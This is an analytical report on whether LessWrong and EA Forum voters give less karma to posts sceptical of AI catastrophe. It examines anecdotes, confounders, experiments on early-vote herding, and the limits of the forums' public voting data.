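### Concerned posts that did badly

Some LessWrong posts have been downvoted despite concluding that AI will probably destroy us. One user announced they were leaving after readers downvoted their essays, which argued that competition under capitalism would lead companies to build AGI and that AGI would cause human extinction. The user complained that nobody had said what was wrong with the argument and called this "emotional rejection."

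A commenter replied that the basic position was "pretty mainstream" on LessWrong and strongly suspected that Yudkowsky held it himself. The commenter thought readers had seen an essay about capitalism, decided it was political and not useful, and downvoted it without much thought. The commenter did not endorse the downvotes and, after only glancing at the essays, said they looked coherent and probably correct. But since nobody could realistically get rid of capitalism, the commenter said, an author who focused on it needed to give readers a good reason to keep reading.

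If the commenter was right, the post lost karma because its subject was unwelcome, its author was unknown and its opening gave readers little reason to go on. A post that doubted AI doom might have lost karma for the same reasons, and its author could easily have thought it was downvoted for its conclusion.

But the departing user denied that the essay was mainstream. Most people say that capitalism makes alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) harder, the user wrote. The essay claimed that capitalism makes alignment structurally impossible, because developers who take the time to do it will lose to competitors who don't. Many LessWrong readers work on alignment or hope that others will succeed at it, and they might dislike that conclusion as much as they dislike complacency. So the post agreed with the majority that AI is dangerous but may have contradicted it about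 what anyone can do. The commenter's explanation was also a guess about other people's votes.

The user said their karma prevented them from publishing one final post until the following Monday. They had concluded that only accepted members of the community could get people to read their posts. The rate limits therefore restricted a pessimist in the way critics fear they restrict sceptics.

Two newcomers who were trying to help were also voted down. A user called laserfiche looked through the 48 posts that LessWrong had tagged as AI safety materials and found that only two had negative scores. One, at −8, was laserfiche's own sample elevator pitch for AI doom. The other, at −12, was the first part of an essay on how urgently people should respond to AI risks. Both were their authors' first posts, and they were the only two in the list with the sprout icon that marks new users.

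If two negative scores had fallen at random among 48 posts, the chance of both landing on the two newcomers' posts would have been 1 in 1,128. But laserfiche noticed the pattern after receiving one of those scores, and newcomers' posts may well be weaker on average. The list could also include successful first posts by people who no longer looked new, because the sprouts presumably disappear once an author has been around for a while or has earned enough karma.

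One commenter thought neither post was very good, because there was already a lot of introductory material on the subject, and the essay had no paragraph breaks and didn't state its conclusion clearly at the top. The commenter hadn't read or voted on the essay, but said such signs were reliable. laserfiche would have expected both posts to finish with scores between 0 and 5, and the commenter agreed that −8 was far from that. Another respondent mostly didn't want new people to write public introductions until they had thought concretely about the problem.

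Neither newcomer lost karma for doubting the danger, since laserfiche put the probability of doom at 50% and said that every future they could imagine in detail turned out badly. The newcomers' experience suggests that a sceptic's first post is likely to be received badly even if voters aren't biased against sceptics. It doesn't rule out that scepticism would make the reception worse.

### A criticism that turned out to be right

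In most of these cases, people disagree about whether the post was any good. A complaint from the EA Forum is more useful because someone other than the voters reportedly checked the criticism. Yarrow Bouchard, who often argues there that AGI is not close, reports getting downvotes for pointing out a methodological error in work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions and surveys experts. Bouchard says the institute later accepted the criticism and revised its research.

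This is Bouchard's own account of the votes and the correction, and it doesn't give the score. If it is accurate, at least some readers voted against a sound criticism. The institute presumably didn't want to find an error in its own work, so its agreement is better evidence that the criticism was sound than agreement from Bouchard's supporters would be.

Readers could still have objected to something else. Bouchard tries to be friendly but admits to sounding "a bit testy" at times, usually in reply to someone harsher. Bouchard says one exchange began with an accusation of bad faith from a person who had misunderstood some standard machine learning terms. Voters might have downvoted such arguments for their tone, or because they didn't understand the technical point. The institute's correction also wouldn't show that Bouchard's other unpopular claims, such as those about when AGI will arrive,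 were right.

Bouchard also told another user to imagine opening a pseudonymous account and arguing that AGI was very unlikely in the near term. Bouchard was confident that the user would earn much less karma per contribution than under their own name, even with the same effort and care. But this experiment would change both the author's reputation and the conclusion, so either could cause a fall in karma. To separate the two, the user would need a second new account that wrote equally careful pieces expressing concern about AI risk.

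The other user thought that EA Forum readers do sometimes downvote people who seem to be from a rival camp, especially when they repeat arguments that regulars have already answered. The user didn't defend this habit, and blamed it mainly on the least thoughtful quarter of voters. The user suspected that LessWrong might do better, having often seen unpopular opinions there with many upvotes and many disagree votes. These must have been comments, since LessWrong's posts have no disagree button. So Bouchard's case may be a poor guide to how LessWrong would have treated the same criticism, despite the similarities between the two sites.

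### A poll about unpopular beliefs

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, asked LessWrong users to post, in quotation marks, something they believed that would get negative karma if they said it earnestly in a normal conversation on the site. Other users could mark it with a tick if they thought it would get negative karma, or with a cross if they thought it would break even or do better.

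The design separates the prediction from the belief. Readers could still tick a statement they thought was true or mark one they thought was absurd with a cross. The quotation marks also gave people some protection. One respondent called the thread "somewhat safer" than a normal discussion and used it to try out a blunt version of a planned post.

Several of the answers were about AI:

- LessWrong underestimates the risk of nuclear war and overestimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction.
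- Counting arguments don't show that AI safety is as hard as MIRI says. (These arguments infer that an AI will probably have bad goals from the fact that there are many more bad goals than good ones.) Even if they are correct, the respondent wrote, they need other premises that are very contestable.
- Work on AI extinction risk now gets far too much money compared with work on making the future better. Catastrophes that leave survivors deserve more attention, especially those that AI might cause.
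- Yudkowsky's popularity, combined with his irrationality in certain respects, makes the community less effective at achieving his own aims.

The first two express the kind of scepticism that critics have in mind. The third comes from someone who still takes dangers from AI seriously, and the fourth from someone convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Another respondent thought readers were wary of posts with an approach like that of AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Other answers had nothing to do with AI. Respondents expected to lose karma for saying that Buddhism had damaged the community's thinking, that the community should exclude fascists, or that God is good and real.

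The poll measures what users expect, and they could be wrong. A user might believe that doubts about extinction lose karma because they have read complaints saying so or remember one bad experience. A large majority of ticks would show that the belief was common. Testing whether it was true would require checking the scores of comments that made the same claims in earnest.

Critch also asked only for beliefs that would do badly, so the answers can't show what proportion of sceptical beliefs people expect to lose karma, or whether they expect the same of comparable statements of concern. The wording of some answers also makes the marks on them hard to interpret. The respondent who criticised Yudkowsky deliberately wrote "the inflammatory version I'd normally soften", so people who ticked it might have been predicting a reaction to its tone. Another participant asked for one answer to be split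 because it made two claims and a single mark couldn't apply to both.

One participant doubted the premise of the question. In their view, a substantive opinion seldom gets negative karma when stated on its own, and people lose karma mainly for replies that others consider bad or unreasonable. If this is right, sceptics could get lower karma than they would for stating the same opinions on their own, because they spend so much time replying to people who disagree with them.

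### Why examples can't give a rate

The posts people cite aren't a random sample. Defenders of LessWrong remember critical posts with very high scores, authors remember their own posts that did badly, and few people mention sceptical posts with modest scores. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post that used past examples to question how far people should trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, raised the same concern about selection. Its author later acknowledged not explaining how they found the examples, and called this a significant oversight because readers needed that information to judge how representative the examples were.

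A critic and a defender of a forum could cite the same posts whether or not its voting is biased. Suppose users write 400 sceptical posts and 1,600 concerned posts of equal quality. If readers vote fairly, perhaps 10% of each group will end up with scores below zero, or 40 sceptical posts and 160 concerned ones. If readers are biased against sceptical posts, the share below zero might rise to 25% for those posts, or 100 posts, and stay at 10% for concerned ones. In either case, the critic could list ten sceptical posts that failed, and the defender could reply with ten that succeeded and ten concerned posts that failed.

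Counting the posts with negative scores would also mislead if we didn't know how many posts of each kind there were. Even on the biased forum, 160 concerned posts have negative scores, compared with 100 sceptical ones, because users wrote four times as many concerned posts. The bias appears only in the rates, which are 25% for sceptical posts and 10% for concerned ones.

Famous sceptical posts with high scores are especially bad at revealing a moderate bias. If readers took 15 points off every sceptical post, one that deserved 792 would still score 777 and seem to prove that the site tolerates doubt, while an ordinary one that deserved 10 would score −5. Any test for bias therefore has to include ordinary posts, most of which neither side has had reason to remember.

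## What would stance bias be, and what else could look like it?

Even if someone sorted every LessWrong post about AI by stance and found that the sceptical ones had less karma on average, that would not settle the argument. Critics would call the gap bias, but defenders could reply that the sceptical posts were worse, ruder, or mostly by little-known writers. It therefore helps to define the bias exactly before counting anything.

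### A definition

Take one post and imagine two versions of it. The same author publishes both on the same day, with equally good evidence and in the same tone. One concludes that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and the other that it probably won't. Stance bias is the difference between the karma the two versions would get:

stance bias = karma with the concerned conclusion − karma with the sceptical conclusion

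If the concerned version would get 30 points and the sceptical one 22, the bias on that post is 8 points. The forum's bias is the average of this difference over all its posts. A positive average means readers penalise scepticism, and a negative one means they favour it.

Only one version of any post exists, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Researchers who study the effects of wording have the same problem. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) asks how much faster a complaint would get an answer if its writer had been polite and everything else had stayed the same. Comparing the average waits for polite and rude complaints usually gives the wrong answer, because the two kinds also differ in other ways, such as topic and length. The paper adds that readers respond to what they think a text says, whatever the writer intended. Any effect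 of stance on LessWrong karma would therefore come from the stance readers perceive, which can differ from the one the writer intended. For example, a commenter on the essay blaming capitalism for AI doom disagreed with its author about whether its view was mainstream.

A post's stance also comes with other features. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the "natural" effect of a feature, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from the "isolated" effect of the feature alone. If sceptical posts tend to be sarcastic, the natural effect of scepticism includes the effect of sarcasm. The natural effect describes how sceptical posts usually do, but the complaint about LessWrong is about the isolated effect. Estimating the isolated effect requires each kind of surrounding text to occur with both stances, so if every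 sarcastic post were sceptical, no amount of data could separate the effects of sarcasm and scepticism.

One experiment changed little besides a paper's conclusion. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a paper about a fictitious study. The paper tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists generally denied. Some reviewers received results that supported the behaviourist view. Others received the same introduction, methods and graph, but with the labels on two of the curves swapped so that the results contradicted it. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Their overall recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively.

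Most posts about AI risk have no labels to swap. An author who argues from analogies and possible mechanisms would need different arguments to reach the opposite conclusion, and somebody would have to judge whether those were as good as the originals. The definition is easiest to apply to posts that report data, such as a survey of researchers or a test of a model, because the results could have come out either way.

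### A gap without bias, and bias without a gap

Suppose that newcomers' posts average 5 points and established authors' posts average 45, whatever their stance, and that sceptics are more often newcomers:

| | Average karma | Share of sceptical posts | Share of concerned posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 5 | 70% | 30% |
| Established authors | 45 | 30% | 70% |

Sceptical posts then average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 45 = 17 points, and concerned posts average 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 45 = 33. The gap is 16 points even though no reader paid attention to stance. Within each group, newcomers or established authors, the gap is zero. The author's standing is a confounder, something that affects both a post's stance and its karma and so creates a false link between them.

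A confounder can also hide a real bias. Suppose instead that established authors write 70% of the sceptical posts and 30% of the concerned ones, and that readers take 10 points off every sceptical post. Sceptical posts then average 23 points (0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 35) and concerned posts average 17 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 45), so sceptical posts score 6 points higher on average despite the penalty.

Neither calculation explains why sceptics are more or less likely to be newcomers. If earlier sceptics lost karma and left, as critics say, then bias helped to make established sceptics rare. Comparing newcomers only with newcomers would miss this, and the voting could look fair because the people who were unfairly downvoted had already left. The definition covers only the votes on a post, given its author's standing on the day it appears, so it leaves out the effect of voting on who stays.

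### Four other explanations

If inexperience explains the gap, concerned newcomers should do as badly as sceptical ones, and established users should do equally well whether they are sceptical or concerned. The poor reception of laserfiche's pitch for AI doom fits this pattern. There is also evidence from other sites that an author's name affects votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) studies Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and defines reputation bias much as this report defines stance bias: if two users posted identical content, the one with the higher reputation would get more upvotes.

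To separate reputation from quality, the researchers looked for "instruments", which are things that affect a user's reputation and affect votes only through it. With this method, the estimated effect of a gold badge was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the estimate from an ordinary regression. If LessWrong is similar, an analyst who adjusts for reputation with an ordinary regression may remove too little of its effect and attribute the rest to stance. But data alone can't show that the instruments affect votes only through reputation, and the result depends on that assumption.

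Sceptical posts might also score lower because they are ruder. If that is the whole explanation, polite sceptical posts should score as well as polite concerned ones, and rudeness should lower scores equally on both sides. But if readers forgive rudeness when they agree with the rest of a post, as one LessWrong user suspected they do with comments, that is stance bias, because changing only a rude post's conclusion would change its score. An analyst therefore can't assume a fixed penalty for rudeness and has to check whether the penalty is the same for both sides.

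Regular readers may downvote some sceptical posts because they are tired of the arguments. If so, sceptical posts that make a new argument should do well, while those that repeat an old one should do badly and attract comments linking to earlier answers. Posts that repeat old arguments for doom should also do badly. If readers keep upvoting those and downvote only the familiar case against doom, boredom doesn't explain the difference.

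The last of these explanations is audience size. Karma is a sum, so it depends on how many people vote as well as what they think. Suppose every vote is worth one point. A post with 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes scores 60, and a post on a narrower subject with 16 upvotes and 4 downvotes scores 12, although 80% of voters approved of each. If sceptics tend to write about technical disputes that few people follow, their posts should have fewer votes but the same points per vote (0.6 in this example). A penalty for stance should lower the points per vote.

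This is one of the easier patterns to look for because vote counts are public, but the test is imperfect. Strong votes change the number of points per vote. Early downvotes also mean fewer people read a post, so although a small number of votes can innocently explain a low score, it can also be a result of bias.

### Early votes

The first few votes move a post up or down the front page, and they may also change what later readers think of it. Either effect is hard to measure from scores alone, because a good post gets upvotes both early and late. Researchers have solved this by casting early votes at random.

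*Social influence bias*, a 2013 paper in *Science* by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site the researchers could not name, according to MIT News. Some comments got an artificial upvote, some got an artificial downvote, and the rest were left alone for comparison. The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it too, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes also led to more downvotes, but they drew enough compensating upvotes to have no lasting effect on average.

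The researchers detected herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or IT. It is not clear which group a LessWrong argument about AI doom most resembles. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the artificial votes brought in more voters but also seem to have changed people's opinions of the comments. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a high rating did not give a comment a better position. A LessWrong user pointed out in *Meta* that the effect could therefore be larger on a site that does sort by popularity, such as LessWrong.

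Reddit is a closer comparison because it ranks posts partly by score. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program that picked the newest Reddit post every two minutes and, at random, upvoted it, downvoted it or did nothing. They checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later, leaving out their own votes. On average, one upvote raised the final score by 11%, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. They attributed the gain from upvotes mainly to greater visibility.

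In a parallel experiment on Reddit comments, one downvote lowered the final score by 37% on average. Glenski and Weninger thought this was probably because Reddit initially shows only the top 200 comments in a thread, so a single downvote can push a comment out of sight. Their results conflict with those of Muchnik and colleagues on whether readers make up for an unfair downvote, possibly because the sites rank comments differently. The averages also call for some caution because most Reddit posts finished with 2 points or fewer, while a few finished with thousands.

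The evidence from LessWrong itself is much thinner. In 2012 an acquaintance of the pseudonymous writer gwern noticed that the highest-scoring articles often had a first comment beginning with "Upvoted". Someone objected that a good article might cause both the comment and the votes. *LW anchoring experiment* describes how gwern tested this. After each new post, a second account left a comment beginning with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", depending on a coin flip, and gave a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". The account didn't vote on the post. A few other authors agreed to do the same with their own posts, and gwern recorded each post's karma about a month later.

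Of the final 17 posts, the eight with a favourable first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged 21. In the main analysis, gwern estimated the difference at almost 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a large effect. But the range of plausible values was wide and included zero.

The main doubts are gwern's own. The sample was tiny, and the average for the favourable group falls to 33 without one post that had 120 points. The scores also don't follow the bell curve that the main analysis assumes. A test that compares only their ranking gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about one time in nine if the comments had no effect. Leaving out the 120-point post raised the p-value to 0.20.

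Still, gwern leaned towards believing there was some effect, arguing that with so few posts, only a "grotesquely large" one could have reached the usual threshold for significance. That is a fair point about the effect's existence, but small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the 23-point difference is a poor guide to its size.

When gwern announced the result on LessWrong in January 2013, with the verdict "maybe" in the title, readers found more problems. One thought the stock reasons made the comments look insane rather than favourable or unfavourable. A participant admitted forgetting to post the comments after the first few times. Readers also discussed a side result. The unfavourable comments lost about six points each and the favourable ones almost none, although both were equally empty. Many sceptical posts criticise somebody's work, so if readers are harder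 on criticism than on praise, this could be another confounder.

In *Hacker News submission analysis*, which is unfinished, gwern upvoted new links at random on Hacker News, whose ranking formula LessWrong uses. A single early upvote roughly doubled the odds that a link would score more than 10, which probably meant it had reached the front page. But new links on Hacker News start on a page that few people visit, so one vote may matter more there than on LessWrong.

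Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, showed posts on racial justice to about a million Facebook users. The posts appeared with supportive comments, opposing comments, a mixture or none. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 45% compared with no comments, while supportive ones made little difference. In a separate experiment with about 5,000 people, opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation behind the posts by 7.5%. So a hostile first comment on a LessWrong post might attract more voters but make them less favourable to the post, and an analyst who looked only at vote counts could mistake the effect of hostility for interest.

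This herding doesn't depend on stance. If the first voters are equally harsh on sceptical and concerned posts, their influence makes scores more erratic without creating a gap between the two groups. But if the first voters lean against sceptical posts, a few committed users who check for new posts several times a day could push those posts down, and later readers with no prejudice of their own would push them down further. The whole gap would count as stance bias, because changing the posts' conclusion would have prevented it, but most of the voters wouldn't be to blame.

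In that case sceptical posts should fall behind in their first hours, while those that start well should keep up with concerned posts that start equally well. But good posts attract votes at every stage, which makes early votes look more influential than they are. On Stack Exchange, Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

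### Is it bias to downvote a false claim?

Defenders of LessWrong could admit that posts doubting AI doom get less karma because of their conclusion, and say that they should, because the conclusion is wrong. This explanation is harder to deal with than the others because stance bias is defined by comparing posts of equal quality, and people disagree about whether being right is part of quality.

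A definition of quality isn't much use whether it includes the truth of a post's conclusion or leaves it out. If it includes truth, a post with a false conclusion can never be as good as one with a true conclusion, and nobody can identify bias without first knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe. If quality covers only evidence and reasoning, physicists are biased when they downvote a neatly argued design for a perpetual motion machine.

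It seems better to ask what readers could have known when they voted. Readers who mark a post down for an error they can identify, or for a claim the available evidence already contradicts, are exercising judgement if they would do the same to a post on the other side. They are biased if the question is still open and they give less credit to equally good evidence and reasoning because of the conclusion they support.

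Some cases will remain unclear, because it can be reasonable to interpret new evidence in light of existing beliefs. Someone who reads that it was 40°C in Oslo in January should suspect the thermometer. A reader with good grounds for expecting AI doom may likewise suspect a hidden flaw in an argument against it, and a well-informed sceptic may suspect one in an argument for it. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* raises this problem with earlier studies in which people seemed to judge evidence by whether they liked the conclusion. The researchers had not controlled for how believable people already found the conclusion, so they could not tell whether people rejected evidence because they disliked the conclusion or because they already doubted it.

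People on both sides of a dispute rate evidence more highly when it supports their view. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, people who believed that violent video games have effects rated the quality of a study that found an effect at 4.7 on average, and that of a study that found none at 3.2. Sceptics rated the study that found no effect higher, at 4.2 compared with 3.4.

A misprint in Mahoney's experiment suggests that we can separate bias from judgement by comparing how often reviewers notice the same error in results they like and results they dislike. The paper said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome results noticed, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones. The reviewers who objected to the error in the unwelcome version were right, and the bias showed in how many missed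 it in the welcome one.

The same could happen on LessWrong. Commenters might find a real flaw in every downvoted sceptical post, and the voting could still be biased if concerned posts with the same flaws were not downvoted. Checking only the sceptical posts would not reveal this.

The answer can also depend on what a post doubts. Posts about the speed of AI progress often make predictions that can later be checked. Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet on slower progress, so a reader who had downvoted a similar forecast as overconfident could now claim to have judged it correctly. But voters had liked the bet itself, even though it was later lost.

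Being right doesn't prove that a reader had good reasons at the time. Hindsight can also affect a post's karma, since someone who reads a 2022 forecast in 2026 can still vote on it. Only votes cast before the outcome was known show how readers treated the forecast without hindsight. If those readers were judging accuracy, they should be as hard on alarming forecasts that fail as on reassuring ones that fail.

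Doubts about danger are different, because events haven't yet shown whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Rapid progress doesn't settle this, since someone can expect AI to surpass humans soon and still think that people will keep it under control. A reader who downvotes a post expressing such doubts can't point to events that disprove it, and has to find fault with the argument. Sometimes that is easy, as with the user who thought that people who worry about AI are afraid of malevolent machines. But when the argument is as good as those that readers accept for the opposite conclusion, the downvote is much harder to defend as a correct judgement.

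Many posts doubt both that AI will improve quickly and that it is dangerous, for example by arguing that AI is safe because it will improve slowly. Readers may have good reason to reject the claim about speed but not the claim about safety. If an analyst groups all sceptical posts together, a low average score could be due entirely to failed predictions about progress, even if readers treated doubts about danger fairly.

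## What voting data can be collected, and what is missing?

Most of the data needed to compare ordinary sceptical and concerned posts is free to download, including the text, date, author, score and vote count of every public post on LessWrong. These records don't show how many people downvoted a post, who they were, or how many people read it without voting. They also leave out posts that moderators rejected or authors later deleted.

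### The query interface

LessWrong and the EA Forum each have a public interface through which programs can query the site's database. Requests are written in GraphQL, a language in which the sender lists the data they want. One sample request in *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* retrieves the top 50 posts, with the title, date, score, vote count, number of comments and author of each. A request can also return a post's length, its topic tags and its author's total karma. The karma total is current, so for an old post it includes everything the author has earned since.

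The interface can't sort posts by a combination of fields, so someone looking for posts with many votes but a low score has to download all the posts and sort them. The software the two forums share also doesn't allow skipping more than 2,000 items into a list. When FJehn (2021) downloaded posts from the EA Forum for *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, the list stopped at 5,000. FJehn thought this had probably left out some posts at random. But if a list is sorted by score, the missing posts will be those with the lowest scores, which matter most to the complaint about LessWrong. A reader suggested downloading one year at a time and joining the results.

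LessWrong now also has simpler pages for AI agents to read, though their lists stop at 100 items.

### The 2026 dataset

People who don't want to write queries can use a public dataset of 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. Its makers collected it through the query interface between 6 and 9 May 2026. For each post, it includes the full text, date, author's name, score, vote count and word count, and whether moderators put the post on the front page or featured it. The posts come from 6,581 named authors, and about half of the posts (22,581) had Frontpage status.

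Only 1,904 posts, or 4.1%, had a score below zero. If the rate is the same for posts about AI, a random sample of 2,000 of them would include about 83 with negative scores. If a fifth of the sample were sceptical and readers treated both sides alike, only about 17 of those 83 would be sceptical. A study that counted only negative scores would therefore need a very large sample, so using the whole range of scores makes more sense.

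The dataset doesn't include tags, authors' karma or the agreement votes on comments. An analyst can get the tags from the query interface and match them to posts by their ID numbers. The dataset also names no author for 1,510 posts, so nobody can adjust their scores for the author's reputation. About 12% of the posts are links, so the argument that readers voted on may be on another site.

The dataset also excludes shortform pages such as Young's, so it contains neither his complaint nor the replies to it. This could matter if sceptics expect a bad reception and put their doubts in brief notes instead of posts. The sceptical posts in the dataset would then be the ones their writers were most confident about, and might be better than average.

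### Why the score doesn't reveal the downvotes

When every vote was worth one point, anyone who knew a post's score and vote count could work out the number of downvotes. For example, a post with 10 points from 20 votes must have had 15 upvotes and 5 downvotes.

The old site showed the percentage of positive votes instead of the vote count, and this usually gave the same information. As a commenter pointed out under *[minor] Separate Upvotes and Downvotes Implimented*, the percentage didn't help when a score was zero, because one vote each way looked the same as fifty each way. Someone suggested casting an upvote, looking at the new percentage and then taking the vote back. The extra upvote would raise the percentage to 67% if there had been one vote each way, but only to 50.5% if there had been fifty.

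Now that some votes count for more than others, the calculation no longer works. A post with 10 points from 20 votes could have got them in any of these ways:

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Share of voters who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 worth 1 point each | 5 worth 1 point each | 75% |
| 19 worth 1 point each | 1 worth 9 points | 95% |
| 3 worth 9 points each | 17 worth 1 point each | 15% |

A nine-point vote is a strong vote from someone with at least 10,000 karma. In the second row, one established user's downvote cancels nearly half of the upvotes. In the third, upvotes from three established users keep the score positive even though almost everyone else disliked the post. The post has half a point per vote in every row, so points per vote are a poor guide to how many readers disapproved.

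Every vote adds or subtracts at least one point, so a post whose score is lower than its vote count must have at least one downvote. A score above the vote count doesn't rule out downvotes, because strong upvotes can offset them.

This has caused confusion. One author described an EA Forum post as heavily downvoted, and a reader objected that an archived copy showed a net score of 64. Someone else pointed out that it had more than 200 votes. If there were exactly 200, each worth one point, 68 were downvotes, but with strong votes the number could be much higher or lower.

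When the LessWrong team added vote counts in 2018, it chose not to show how many votes were upvotes and how many were downvotes. It wanted readers to see how much interest a post had attracted without dwelling on whether people on their side were being downvoted.

The author's automatic vote also complicates the data. According to *LW Update 2018-07-01*, new posts, unlike comments, started with a strong upvote from their author. If this is still the default, a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's post starts at 1. If sceptics are more often newcomers, their posts would have lower scores before anyone read them. An analyst should subtract the author's vote, although this takes some guesswork because authors can cancel it and their vote weight changes over time.

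### An attempt to measure controversy

FJehn wanted to know whether posts on the EA Forum had become more controversial, and borrowed a formula from Reddit. It raises the total number of votes to a power, which is the smaller of the upvote and downvote counts divided by the larger. A post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 60 to the power of 10/50, or about 2.27. A post with 50 upvotes and one downvote scores about 1.08, and a post with no downvotes scores zero. By this measure, average controversy spiked in 2016 and 2018 and then declined.

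The formula needs separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, and FJehn didn't explain where these came from. A reader who tried the link to the code got an error. If FJehn calculated the counts from scores and vote totals as though every vote were worth one point, the results would be unreliable from late 2018, when the EA Forum introduced strong votes. A post with 40 points from 20 votes would seem to have 30 upvotes and minus 10 downvotes. Strong upvotes would make posts look less controversial than they were, which could explain at least part of the decline.

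Another reader noticed that a post's first downvote raises the post's value from 0 to more than 1, so the average depends heavily on how many posts have no downvotes. FJehn redrew the graph without those posts and found a similar trend. This answers the reader's objection, but it would not correct any errors in the counts.

Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or individuals, and so did several of the best-received ones. FJehn hadn't read most of the controversial posts and couldn't say whether readers disliked criticism or whether those posts were careless. Downvotes are also hard to interpret. One commenter downvoted only posts they thought nobody should have written, and often upvoted posts they disagreed with. If most voters did the same, the formula would measure disagreement about whether a post was worth writing rather than about whether it was right.

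There may be a way to get the true split between upvotes and downvotes. In 2018 a LessWrong team member said an outsider could look up each vote in anonymised form and count the upvotes, though it would be "a bit of a pain". An EA Forum user later said that the numbers of ordinary and strong votes in each direction were available for every post, but explained how to get them only in a private message. Anyone planning a study could ask the team whether either method still works.

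### Comparing scores from different years

A score of 40 in 2012 isn't comparable to a score of 40 in 2026, because the number of readers and the weights of their votes have changed. A user's strong vote also gains weight as they gain karma. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, argued that the resulting inflation in scores strongly favours recent posts. When a user published graphs of LessWrong's activity in 2018, a member of the team said the rise in karma on the team's own graph was mostly due to the new voting system.

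If sceptical posts made up a larger share of all posts in years when scores were low, their average score would be lower than that of concerned posts, even if readers had treated the two alike in every year.

FJehn adjusted for inflation by dividing each post's karma by the average for the month it was posted. The EA Forum later used the same method for a list of its top posts, but one user noticed that most of the highest-ranked posts were still no more than about a year old. This was probably because the spread of scores had grown, with the most popular posts scoring further above the average than before. A commenter on FJehn's analysis had suggested correcting for this by measuring how many standard deviations each post was from the average.

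It is simpler to rank posts within each month. Suppose a post from 2016 scored 25 and came 10th out of 100, while a post from 2025 scored 40 and came 120th out of 400. The later post has more points, but it beat only 70% of the posts from its month, while the earlier one beat 90%. A few very high scores can't distort a ranking. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart two posts scored, so an analyst should also report the difference in points. It would be best to rank posts about AI only against each other, since interest in the subject has changed too, and to use longer periods for years with few such posts.

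None of these methods can account for votes that arrive years later. One EA Forum post from 2014 had 70 points from 69 votes in 2019, and later 179 points from 125 votes. The 56 extra votes added 109 points, or almost two each. Another user recalled that their 2015 post stayed at about 10 points for most of its history, then gradually rose to 59. Both forums let readers sort posts by score, so old posts that are already popular probably attract most of the late votes.

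Old votes may also have changed in value. In 2018 the LessWrong team planned to apply the new weights to votes already cast. The EA Forum apparently never did this, which is why many of its old comments have exactly as many points as votes. Comparing scores with vote counts would work as a check on LessWrong too. If every vote on a post is worth one point, its score can't be higher than its vote count, and the two numbers must be both odd or both even.

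An outsider can avoid the problem for future posts by recording their scores every few hours from the day they appear. This would also show whether sceptical posts fall behind early, and keep a record of posts that their authors later delete. Older posts may have a partial record. *List of all items*, an index of field names in the documentation for a third-party program, includes fields for the dates when a post's score passed 2, 30, 45, 75, 125 and 200. The index doesn't show whether the public can read these fields.

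### Posts that are missing

A download leaves out posts that have already been deleted. *EA EDA*, an analysis of EA Forum activity in 2023, used data collected the following May and warns that it misses anything deleted by then. Deletions can hide a bias if authors are quicker to remove posts that did badly. Suppose five sceptical posts scored 20 and five scored −10, for an average of 5. If three of the low-scoring posts are deleted, the average of the remaining seven rises to about 11. Authors who are worried about AI doom presumably delete failures too, so the comparison is distorted only if one side has more failures or is quicker to delete them.

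Moderators also reject some newcomers' first posts and comments, and by 2023 they had begun to publish these in a separate log, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the team's announcement, describes the dilemma behind this log. Approving weak posts and leaving them to the voters wastes many people's time, but blocking them makes everyone rely on the moderators' judgement.

Several of the standard reasons for rejection could affect sceptical newcomers more than others. Moderators hold posts about AI to a higher standard, and may reject an author for ignoring earlier discussion, failing to answer basic arguments, or attacking a position without making clear who holds it. Concerned newcomers face the same reasonable demands, but someone arguing against the site's prevailing views has more earlier discussion to answer. A user who looked through the log found messages from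 cranks, an article in Chinese and "friendly reminders that the current AI is not superintelligent yet".

If moderators reject more of the weak sceptical posts than of the weak concerned ones, the remaining sceptical posts will be better on average, which could hide a bias among voters. But a team member has said moderators try to be lenient towards criticism of AI risk. If so, more weak sceptical posts may get through and receive low scores, which would make voters look more biased than they are. Rejection also removes posts that voters would once have voted below zero, so a fall in the number of negative scores after 2023 wouldn't prove that readers had become more tolerant.

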